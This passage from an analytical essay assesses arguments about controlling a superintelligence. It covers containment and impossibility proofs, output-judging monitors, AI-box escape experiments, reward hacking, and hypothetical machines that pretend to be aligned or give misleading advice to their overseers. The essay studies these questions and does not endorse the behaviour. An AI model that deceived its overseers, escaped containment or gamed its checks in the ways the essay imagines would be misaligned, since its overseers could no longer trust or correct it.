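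The result depends on keeping the veto out of the child's reach. Balogh has no general result about whether the child would choose to keep the veto, and did not test a child more capable than its mother. The veto is therefore closer to an external restraint than to a maternal instinct. Balogh does prove that if a learner's goal and inputs do not depend on what happens to other people, it will learn exactly the same behavior whichever outcomes we label as harmful. This bears on Hinton's plan because it means that care has to come from outside the learner.

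Hinton's critics mostly object to the image of AI as a mother and people as its babies. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the matter, and that nobody should have to give up human dignity or agency. That is a good reason not to want to be in a baby's position, but Li also calls AI a powerful tool, and Vinge said a superintelligence would not be a tool. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would prefer collaboration between people and machines to instilling values in the machines. People would then need something to offer a partner that outdid them at practically everything. A TechCentral.ie columnist calls the proposal sexist, but Hinton could say "parent" instead of "mother" without weakening it.

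Dogs get food, shelter and medical care from far more intelligent beings and influence their owners all day long, but they have very little control. An owner decides what a dog eats, whether it breeds and often when it dies. The relationship mixes real care with exploitation. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) describes how people treat pets almost as persons while using livestock as tools of industry, and how they bred dogs, sheep and horses to suit human needs. A superintelligence that enjoyed our company might likewise alter us to make us better companions.

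The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination explains what is wrong with the dog's position even when the owner is kind. On this account, one party dominates another if it can interfere with the other unchecked, whether or not it ever does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would have this power over its overseers simply because of the gap in capability, so reforming institutions would not help. That seems right for a machine already at large, but a machine that its engineers could still stop would not have unchecked power, even though it was more intelligent than they were.

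In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) suggests expecting no more of intelligent machines than we do of well-behaved people and trained animals, namely behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. This standard is sensible for a robot waiter. But we tolerate a dog's occasional lapses because one dog can do only limited harm, whereas a superintelligence that behaved well on 999 days out of 1,000 might do irreparable harm on the remaining day.

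### Humans who serve ants

Neither the baby nor the dog chose the other party's aims, but engineers hope to choose a machine's. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had chosen the aims of humans. He assumes that the humans obey, and asks whether the ants would be satisfied. By alignment he means that humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. The humans stand for a machine with something like Vinge's strong superhumanity, which differs from us in kind. Conitzer tells the story in seven imaginary memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

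The first memoirist builds bridges for an ant colony and spears an anteater, caring more about the kill than about personal safety. These humans do their jobs well but never develop science, so when ants begin to die in large numbers, nobody knows why. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. They have covered much of the land with anteater farms so they can release the animals beside ant colonies and spear them. Stories about machines that pursue a reward too literally usually involve a mistake the designers could have foreseen. Conitzer stresses that the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and could not understand one even afterwards.

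The ants might therefore prefer tighter limits. The third group of humans is allowed to study anything in their free time but to help only in the old ways, so they identify a deadly fungus but can't treat it, and they keep building bridges. In the fourth memoir, humans are allowed only to pass on information. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease. The fifth group is allowed to act on their theories only if the ants can recognize the action. They turn infected ants away from the colony but are not allowed to use an antifungal drug, and many colonies eventually collapse.

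In the sixth memoir, humans treat the ants' most important concepts as sacred and everything else as open to change. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants. The ants might have liked to see other planets too, but they stay on Earth because a modified ant hill would violate the concept of the Ant Hill. The last memoirist works for a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the Council has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure the question has an answer, since an ant able to understand the choice would no longer be the same sort of creature.

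These humans obey the ants perfectly but still fail them, because the ants don't know enough to ask for the best help or to ask humans to avoid some of the worst harm. So even if a machine would follow our instructions, we may have difficulty giving it the right ones. This is awkward for Good's condition, because if the ants asked how to keep humans under control, they might be no more able to understand the honest answer than the theory of infectious disease.

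But the ants lose control in only some of the memoirs. Humans who only build bridges, share information or turn away the sick are doing what the ants direct. The ants keep control but miss a cure, and the fungus would presumably have killed those colonies anyway. They lose control when humans are allowed to use methods that the ants cannot understand. Conitzer's examples are therefore better evidence that control conflicts with benefit than that control is impossible, and he acknowledges that people might settle for some of these outcomes.

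People can also ask for things in a way that ants presumably cannot. A patient who knows nothing about antibiotics can still say "cure me by any safe means". This is a great advantage, but it leaves someone else to decide what is safe. If the machine has options that nobody has imagined, it will have to judge what the patient would have thought of them, which is the Council's job.

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind, and he describes several kinds that would at least partly avoid the ants' problem. AI might surpass us at everything but not by much, understanding each subject about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and help. Or AI might be far ahead only in certain abilities, such as speed or engineering, and worse than us in others. Or it might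 imitate people extremely well with little real understanding. Such machines could still kill everyone, for example by releasing a new organism, but we could at least understand what we wanted to forbid.

He also considers AI that is not superintelligent but could build something that is. We could try to stop it from doing so or ask it for help, though it would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence. Finally, he considers a vastly superior intellect that lacks only the experience of being human, so aligning it would mostly mean supplying that experience.

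If a machine really is to us as we are to ants, Conitzer thinks a lot depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving matters to it. But they would be giving up control, and the right thing to do might not suit them. Conitzer's example is that it might be right to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with lizards.

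### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that we could be in the ants' position. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a superintelligence would not differ in kind from humans, as humans do from ants. It might think faster and remember more, but people could make up for both with time, writing and computers.

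Part of Deutsch's case comes from the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and so can a person with pencil and paper. But a person can run a program without understanding it. Suppose a machine proves a theorem in ten million short steps. Someone checking one step a second, eight hours a day, would finish in just under a year and might still have no idea why the theorem was true. So Deutsch also needs the claim that a mind able to understand some explanations can eventually understand them all. He is probably right that ants are a poor model for us, since an ant could not check even one step, but that does not show that no mind is above ours.

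Conitzer does not see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding, since people still do not grasp quantum physics intuitively after a century. This is a weak example, because physicists use the theory successfully, and Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks we can understand it well as a theory of many universes. Minai thinks that what a machine could perceive and do would be so unlike what we can that we would typically share no framework for agreeing on values, just as humans share none with other animals. But a machine that had learned from human writing would at least start with our concepts, so it might understand us even if we did not understand it.

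To decide between these views, we would need a machine whose predictions kept coming true, showing that it knew something important, and which honestly tried to teach people what it knew. If able students could not understand it after decades, with every aid short of changing their brains, and this happened repeatedly, Deutsch would very likely be wrong. If people always caught up eventually, his view would become more plausible, though the next discovery might still be beyond them. The test would fail with a dishonest machine, because it could teach badly on purpose.

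If Deutsch is right, people can in principle learn enough to give a superintelligence sensible instructions. That largely answers Conitzer, but it does not answer Russell. People have conquered and enslaved one another throughout history, and on Deutsch's view the victims were universal explainers too. They lost to people with better weapons, greater numbers or more time to prepare, and a superintelligence as fast as Vinge's prisoner would have far more time than we would.

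## Has anyone proved that control is impossible?

Comparisons with gorillas, babies and ants can at most show that we would probably lose control of a superintelligence, whereas a proof would show that we would certainly lose it, however skilful the builders were and whatever they built. Several people say they have such a proof, and their arguments start from quite different premises.

### An argument from definitions

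The futurist Ray Kurzweil has written that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". The historian George Dyson thinks that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to be intelligent. Rudnick agrees that control is impossible but complains that neither of them spelled out why. His own argument relies only on definitions. Slightly condensed, it goes:

1. A superintelligence is essentially more intelligent than every human.
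2. Anyone who solves the control problem has a way of limiting what a superintelligence can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So a human who solved the control problem would be at least as intelligent as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the first premise, so no human can solve the control problem.

He means that the idea of control contradicts itself, so that there is no possible world in which humans control a superintelligence.

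The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick restricts this premise to superintelligences because a fungus can steer an ant, even though the ant is more intelligent. He admits that he does not really know why superintelligences should be different. He suggests there may be a threshold of intelligence beyond which less intelligent beings can no longer impose limits, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power. This may be true, but it is a guess about the world, so it cannot support an argument that is supposed to follow from definitions.

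Rudnick supports the premise mainly by comparing control to chess. No human can win a fair game against AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. A human might win by cheating, for instance by taking days over each move while the program gets minutes, or by using a more powerful computer. Rudnick then describes control as a game played across the whole world, where the only rules are the laws of physics. Neither side can break those laws, so he concludes that the more intelligent side must win.

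But someone who cannot beat AlphaZero can still switch it off, take extra time or use another computer. This would be cheating at chess, but the rules of chess don't apply to controlling a superintelligence. Chess is also a pure contest of skill only because both sides start with the same pieces. A club player with a king and queen will beat AlphaZero with a lone king from almost any position, because AlphaZero has no good defense. Controlling a superintelligence could be more like an even game or more like this ending, depending on what each side starts with.

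Rudnick could reply that a superintelligence, unlike AlphaZero, would know about its plug and would have prepared. He describes a 2002 experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played a confined machine that could communicate only by text. Another person played the gatekeeper and stood to gain $10 by keeping the machine in. Yudkowsky played twice, got out both times, and has not explained how. This is a good reason to distrust gatekeepers, but a claim about every possible world is false if it has even one exception. It is unlikely, but logically possible, that a cleaner unplugs a superintelligence on its first morning, before it has communicated with anyone.

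### Gandhi and the button

Engineers could also set the limits before the machine becomes superintelligent. They might build a machine no more intelligent than themselves and give it a goal, which it would keep as it improved itself because changing the goal would make it less likely to achieve the original one. Yudkowsky and Bostrom give the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would not press a button that made him want to kill them. If this approach works, people will have limited a superintelligence without being as intelligent as it is.

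A superintelligence might also consent. Rudnick imagines a human mind copied onto a very fast computer. People ask it not to harm anyone, and it agrees. This may be unlikely, but it is logically possible.

Rudnick answers both objections by revising his premises so that only a "significant" limit counts as control. A limit is significant only if it would not exist without our intervention and lasts as long as the machine does. The first requirement is sensible. A machine built on Earth cannot affect places that light from Earth will never reach, but this gives nobody control over it. The second requirement excludes Gandhi, because an injury to his brain might change his moral views, and he might then press the button. Likewise, a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the machine's memory, or the machine might withdraw its consent. We therefore cannot know that the limit will last, and Rudnick concludes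 that it is not significant.

This reply succeeds by redefinition, because it confuses a limit that lasts with one that is guaranteed to last. In some possible world, no cosmic ray ever flips the wrong bit, and a machine keeps its original goal until someone dismantles it. The people who gave it that goal placed a lasting limit on it, even if they could never be sure of this. Rudnick can exclude this case only by requiring a guarantee, but then intelligence is no longer the deciding factor. He allows that an even greater superintelligence could control an ordinary one, yet it could not rule out every possible accident either, so by this standard it would lack control, as would a person driving a car or anyone controlling anything else.

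He is right, though, that Gandhi's restraint depends on Gandhi himself. A machine that keeps its goal only because of its own preferences is aligned, but people do not yet control it. If the goal did change, they would need another way to stop the machine.

### A program that calculates and then does harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from Turing's theorem that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program, H, could always determine whether a given program would eventually stop. We could then write a program, Contrary, that runs H on Contrary itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. Contrary would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

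Alfonseca and colleagues divide the problem of containment into two functions. The first, Harm, takes a program and its input and determines whether running the program would harm people. The second, Control, blocks the program if it would do harm and runs it otherwise. They then show that Harm is impossible by constructing a program with just two instructions:

1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

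T is a pure calculation with no access to the outside world, so the first instruction cannot hurt anyone. The program reaches the second instruction only if T stops, so it does harm exactly when T stops. We could therefore use a Harm function that was right about every program to determine whether any T stops on any I, which Turing proved no program can do.

Suppose T checks the even numbers from 4 upward for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says that no such number exists, so whether the two-line program is dangerous depends on whether the conjecture is true. A perfect Harm function would have to settle this conjecture and every other question that someone could write into T.

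The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the program being intelligent, so the same result holds for ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that we cannot prove that opening an app on a phone will not start a nuclear war, yet we use our phones every day. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, because a machine that learns is harder to predict. This worry is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem.

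To apply the theorem to superintelligence, they assume that the machine could simulate any program on any input and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are also true of a babysitter. She could work through T with pencil and paper, and she is physically able to hurt the child. Parents can still have good reason to trust her, because her ability to run any calculation doesn't mean she is disposed to do harm when she finishes it.

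### Checkers that say no

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but engineers can often manage without one. For example, they can reject the two-line program after reading its second line, without settling Goldbach's conjecture.

A checker could approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. It would reject many harmless programs, but if its definition of harm was right, it would never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, we would have to live with a small but positive error rate. They do not mention that all the errors could be unnecessary rejections. Their definition of containment excludes such a checker because it requires us to run every harmless program, but safety does not require that.

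A checker that rejects every program is perfectly safe but useless, and nobody knows whether a better one could ever approve a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues think it couldn't. They argue that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that a machine that helped us with epidemics or poverty would have to take in the state of the whole world. This objection is serious, especially since nobody has a precise definition of harm, but it is a judgment about engineering rather than a proof.

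One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows that a problem no algorithm can solve in general may still be solvable in particular cases. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. No algorithm can recognize busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that the best candidate known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody knew whether a better one existed. In 2024, an online collaboration proved that no five-state program beats it.

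Time limits offer another way around the theorem. We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. If the two-line program has to shut down after a million steps, we can run only T, in isolation, and see whether it finishes in time.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that builders don't have to work with arbitrary AIs. Builders can start with a few operations that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many machines this way, all with that property.

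A basic neural network, for example, does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs. We could try them all and use a program that determines whether an output is acceptable to check each result. This would show whether the network ever produces an unacceptable output, but even with only 100 bits of input, a computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years.

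Checking only the outputs that the network produces takes much less work. In the design that Melo and colleagues propose, the judge examines each output before it leaves the system and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless stock reply. This works only if the network always stops, since otherwise the judge might wait forever. An agent that runs the same network in a loop might never stop, so they would either add a counter that eventually forces it into a final state or make its reward fall over time until continuing was no longer worthwhile.

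The guarantee depends on how good the judge is. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice, and that a machine that is certain to stop may still be misaligned. A judge that looks at one output at a time might approve a hundred messages that are each harmless but together carry out a terrible plan. Stopping a machine also doesn't undo what it has already done, which might include persuading someone to build another. These problems may be very hard, but they are different from the halting problem.

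### Four ways to stop a car

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) distinguishes four kinds of control. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
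- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that none of these can provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. Against explicit control, he uses the paradox of someone ordering the machine, "Disobey!" Whether the machine obeys or disobeys, he argues, it violates the order, so it is out of control.

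The paradox applies only to explicit control, where the machine takes every order literally, and even there it shows very little. If a sergeant shouts "Disobey!" at a platoon, the soldiers will still halt when told to. They fail to follow the first order only because nobody could carry it out. Under implicit or aligned control, the machine could ask what the speaker meant, and under delegated control, it does not wait for orders.

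Delegated control gives people no control by definition, but Yampolskiy also argues that it is unsafe. He says a superintelligent adviser with the same values as ours would not be very useful, and one with superior values would have to force those values on us or replace us with people who shared them. But an adviser with our values can still be useful because of what it knows, just as a patient needs a doctor even when both want only the patient's recovery.

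Yampolskiy offers no separate proof about implicit and aligned control. He treats them as compromises between the two extremes, with no guarantee of safety or control. Probably nobody can guarantee both, but a car that stops safely on request 999,999 times in a million gives its passenger a good deal of each. He replies that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This standard would rule out much more than AI, since people have lived with nuclear weapons for decades without any guarantee. Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a shorter version of his case, goes further and concludes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable", which does not follow from the lack of a guarantee.

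He also poses a dilemma about malicious people. If they can control the machine, it is dangerous, and if they can't, the rest of us have lost control of it too. But people can share control. For example, a bank vault can require two keys held by different employees, so that a lone thief can't open it but the employees can open it together.

More recently, Yampolskiy has compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which reconstructs people's arguments about AI risk premise by premise, includes his argument that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while it modified itself and dealt with malicious people. There might be no second chance after a mistake. The comparison is too strong, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and no known law rules out correct software.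 He is extrapolating from the record of complex software, which is admittedly poor.

A risk that never reaches zero does not make catastrophe inevitable. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and it keeps falling toward zero over longer periods. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however long the machine runs. Yampolskiy expects control to get harder as machines improve, so he would presumably reject the second case. He may well be right, but his view is a forecast rather than a proof.

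### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. Nobody has done this for the control of superintelligence, and he places the burden of proof on those who claim that control is possible.

This is a good rule for people who want to build a superintelligence. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if no critic has shown that it is deadly. The rule makes less sense for research, because research is how people find out whether a problem can be solved. The lack of a proof that control is possible is also not evidence that it is impossible. Yampolskiy himself notes that earlier writers who called control impossible had no rigorous proof either.

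He quotes several people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. People also say "impossible" when they mean only that they can't see how to do something, and Yudkowsky admits he has always used the word this way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, since people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Christiano adds that even a proof of impossibility would be useful, because it would help everyone agree not to build the machine.

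### What it costs to agree

Some of the strongest recent results are about the resources that alignment would require. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and machines would have to communicate before they agreed about what matters.

In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, consider M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. For each objective, the world can be in any of D states, and a function gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The agents have different initial beliefs and different private information. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and do not mislead one another. Agreement should be at least as hard for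 real agents, which lack these advantages.

The most general result is that, in the worst case, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Twice as many objectives means twice as many bits, and twice as many agents means four times as many. Suppose one person and one machine want to agree to within 0.01. For ten objectives, the formula gives about 270 bits, leaving aside a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. For a million objectives, it gives about 27 million. A computer could send that many in a moment, but a person who answered one yes-or-no question a second, eight hours a day, would need about two and a half years.

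Nayebi proves a higher bound under stronger assumptions. Each message can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, their private information has a particular structure, and they have to reconcile their initial beliefs in a particular way before they do anything else. If those beliefs are at least a distance ν apart, the bound becomes

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)).

The problem here is D. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

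But Nayebi also proves that the agents can always reach agreement, with at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, though that may be far too many to be practical. The practical advice is to agree on a short list of objectives rather than try to encode every human value. The result is also about alignment rather than control, since engineers who can reliably stop a machine do not need to agree with it on a long list of objectives.

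Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Nayebi concludes that, when D is large, it is "globally inevitable" for agents that have limited computing power and learn from samples. It is hard to prevent because disasters are rare. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million cases, testers who look at 100,000 random cases have a 90% chance of missing it. They could do much better by looking for dangerous cases on purpose, as Nayebi recommends.

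### Other recent results

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a companion paper by Nayebi, shows that if an attacker has altered an AI agent in some unknown way, no general method can verify that the agent is safe. This would be true even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem. The result assumes an arbitrary agent and an unlimited future. The paper also shows that people can audit an agent over a fixed, finite period with reasonable effort.

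*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that full control of AI agents is impossible. It assumes that an AI system general enough to be a superintelligence could run any computation, which would make its behavior undecidable. The argument therefore has the same limits as the one about the two-line program.

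Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think misalignment is inevitable, so they suggest letting many different AI agents keep one another in check. In ten ethical debates between language models, they found that the opinions expressed by open models changed much more often than those expressed by proprietary ones. But a human tried to provoke the proprietary models, while two contrarian models provoked the open ones, so the difference may not be due to openness. Changes of opinion in a debate are also weak evidence that AI agents could restrain a superintelligence.

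*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes bolder claims. One is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, so a policy chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But engineers do not choose policies at random, and a set with measure zero can still be easy to choose from. Fractions have measure zero among the numbers between 0 and 1, yet anyone can choose 1/2. Another claim is that training a safe system would take abundant examples of rare disasters, which is a contradiction. But rare events can be simulated often, as they are when pilots practice for engine failures in simulators.

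*The Alignment Trap* also contains a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that it is as hard as showing that a complicated logical formula has no exceptions, and no known method can always do that quickly. This is a worst-case result too, and builders can try to avoid the worst cases. The paper recommends limiting the power of AI systems to keep verification feasible. This advice is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that a safety-critical AI system is a "logical impossibility". That conclusion depends on defining AI as technology for situations that nobody can list in advance.

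*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings to shape a model's behavior. It argues that no system trained this way can represent diverse human values very closely, withstand attacks and changed conditions, and keep its use of resources manageable all at once. This may be an important problem for companies that use the method, but control does not require a machine to represent everyone's values closely, and people could train a superintelligence in some other way.

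### Which kind of impossibility?

Rudnick's argument, the "Disobey!" paradox and the definition of AI in *The Alignment Trap* are all used to argue that the idea of control or safety contradicts itself. In each case, a reasonable change of definition removes the contradiction, so it is only apparent by the test that Good applied to paradoxes. We can ask for limits that last without asking for certainty that they will, and for a machine that we can stop without requiring it to carry out nonsensical orders. We can ask for safety in situations that nobody has listed one by one, as we already do when we license human drivers.

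The results of Alfonseca and colleagues, the results of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, and the result about altered agents in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* all belong to the theory of computation. They would show that control is impossible only if no superintelligence could belong to any class of machines whose safety people can establish, and nobody has proved that.

The remaining claim is that intelligence by its nature puts control beyond any human project. The chess comparison, Yudkowsky's two escapes and the perpetual safety machine all support it to some extent, but none is a proof. The results about computational difficulty come closest to one, because we could not complete a task that takes longer than the age of the universe, even if it is possible in theory. But the bounds Nayebi proves apply only to agreement about many objectives, the trilemma only to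 one training method, and the coNP result only to the hardest cases of verification.

Whether Good's condition can be met therefore remains an open question. A docile superintelligence would have to tell us that no perfect checker of all programs exists, but it might be able to give us a single machine with a proof that we could control it.

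## What would have to be true for a machine to tell us how to control it?

Good's proviso mentions only docility, but a perfectly docile machine could still leave people without control. For its advice to work, seven things would have to be true, and any one of them could fail on its own:

1. A method of control has to exist. If none does, an honest machine will search for one and report that it found nothing.
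2. The machine has to be able to find the method. If the method depends on a theorem that would take the machine a thousand years to prove, it can only admit that it does not know.
3. The machine has to be willing to tell us. It might know the method and decline to discuss it, like the machine in Good's science fiction story that would not design its replacement.
4. It has to tell the truth and leave out nothing vital. It might describe a shutdown switch accurately but not mention that the switch has no effect on backup copies.
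5. People have to be able to understand and test the answer. Good reckoned that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. If the method takes a hundred million to explain, no single engineer will ever know whether it is right.
6. People need time to act on the answer. The method might require new chips in every data center, which would take three years, when a rival company will finish a more dangerous machine in one.
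7. The method has to keep working on later machines. It might let engineers read a machine's plans before it acts, but fail on a successor that plans in a way they cannot read.

Good's word "docile" covers only willingness and honesty. Even an honest machine can mislead people unintentionally. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes a test for whether another AI is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. The agent names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the AI taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer may not think to look for it.

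An honest report that no method of control exists would still be valuable, because people could switch the machine off while it was willing to let them. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), similarly argues that AI systems doing safety research can produce evidence of how dangerous the problem is even if they cannot solve it. A hostile machine could make the same report to discourage people from looking for a method, but it would have little reason to do so if it expected them to respond by switching it off.

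The seven requirements are not independent. A willing and honest machine could simplify its explanation, warn people to hurry and design the method with its successors in mind. Multiplying seven separate guesses therefore probably makes Good's condition look harder to meet than it is. For example, if each requirement had a 90% chance of being true, multiplying would give only about a 48% chance that all seven were true.

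### Why Good could expect a capable adviser

Designing a means of control is an intellectual activity, like designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human engineer at both. The premise behind Good's intelligence explosion therefore also implies that the machine would be capable of advising us on how to control it, if a method exists.

An ultraintelligent machine is not quite guaranteed to find a way for us to control it. A machine could predict earthquakes better than any human and still fail to predict most of them. If a method of control is only slightly beyond human engineers, an ultraintelligent machine will probably find it, but nobody knows how far beyond them such a method is.

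An explosion also does not require a machine that is good at everything. A machine that could design only chips and learning algorithms might start one while knowing little about how to control a mind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives a reason why a machine might have one skill without the other. Engineers can usually find out quickly whether a change has made an AI more capable, but some alignment failures may appear only after days of work, and others are so new or rare that nobody has a test for them. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. A position paper, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, which some forecasters have used to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

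Carlsmith expects that an AI able to take control away from people could also do alignment research as well as the best humans. It would probably have to solve alignment for itself eventually, to make its own successors share its goals. This argument is less convincing for a machine that takes control through one narrow skill, such as breaking into computers. But Good's machine is broadly capable by definition, so he could reasonably expect it to be a good adviser.

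### Trusting the machine before controlling it

An obvious objection is that asking the machine how to control it seems circular, since we would need its advice to control it but could not trust that advice unless we already controlled it. If so, Good's condition could help only people who already had control.

But to trust someone's advice, we only need them to be honest when they give it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he begs them to let him go. The crew can trust this advice without having lasting control over Odysseus, because he only has to be sincere when he gives it and the ropes restrain him afterward. People might likewise make a machine docile for long enough to answer their question, using methods too weak to control it forever. For example, they could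 train it to be honest, or ask it before it has had a chance to form plans of its own.

Whether such means would work depends mostly on how much more capable the machine is than its engineers. They can correct many of its mistakes and catch many of its lies if the gap is small, but if it is large, they may end up training the machine to say whatever they find convincing.

In a comment on Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Yudkowsky asked how people who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train a machine to give them good ones. His example was a foundation that expects human-level AI in 2050 and wants a machine that would tell it if this forecast were groundless. The foundation can train the machine only on its own writings, and whenever it holds an essay contest about its mistakes, its judges give the prize to someone who reassures them.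 A machine that learns from such judges will reassure them too, however obedient it is. Clymer's follow-up, *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, sums up the worry as "garbage-in, garbage-out".

Clymer proposed to get around this in small steps. People would begin with an AI that could do what a top researcher does in three months. That AI would help them build and check one that could do six months' work, and so on up to many decades. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer granted that control would not survive such a chain, because the last machines would be able to disobey. But he argued that trust could survive it if each machine had good reason to trust the next. The plan would then depend on whether the early machines were only pretending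 to be aligned, and Clymer thinks the main problem people have to solve is making sure they are not. The chain would not by itself meet Good's condition, but one of the trusted machines might tell people how to control the others.

Carlsmith also starts with an adviser well short of superintelligence. An AI that did alignment research as well as the best humans, but much faster, might be enough. Building one safely is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they couldn't build a safe superintelligence without help.

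Good thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. In that case, a machine clever enough to be a useful adviser might soon be replaced by one clever enough to fool everybody.

A weak adviser may not find a method, and a strong one may deceive us, so the plan needs a machine that is strong enough to solve the problem but weak enough for people to make it docile by ordinary means. There may be no such machine. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticizes AI companies for planning to rely on slightly superhuman AI to solve a problem they consider too hard for themselves, without knowing how hard it is. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan alone, but it does not show that the plan is circular.

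### How much sound advice proves

Suppose people ask a machine how to control it, and its advice passes all their checks. They now have to decide how much more to trust the machine. Good thought a rational person should always weigh how probable a claim was before the evidence came in, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The numbers below are only an illustration.

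The engineers are 70% sure at first that the machine is docile, and assume that it is hostile otherwise. A docile machine's advice would pass their checks 90% of the time. If a hostile machine's advice would pass with probability h, the chance that a machine is docile, given that its advice has passed, is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × h).

Suppose engineers check 1,000 machines, of which 700 are docile and 300 are hostile, and 90% of the docile ones pass. If hostile machines pass just as often, 630 docile and 270 hostile machines will pass. The engineers will have learned nothing, because 70% of the machines that pass are docile, the same share as before the check. If only 10% of hostile machines pass, 30 of them will pass alongside the 630 docile ones, so about 95% of the machines that pass will be docile. The engineers will also learn a lot when a machine fails, because only about 21%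 of those that fail will be docile.

A machine's advice is therefore evidence of its docility only to the extent that the checks can distinguish docile machines from hostile ones. Brilliant advice doesn't show that a machine is docile if a hostile machine would have given advice that looked just as brilliant.

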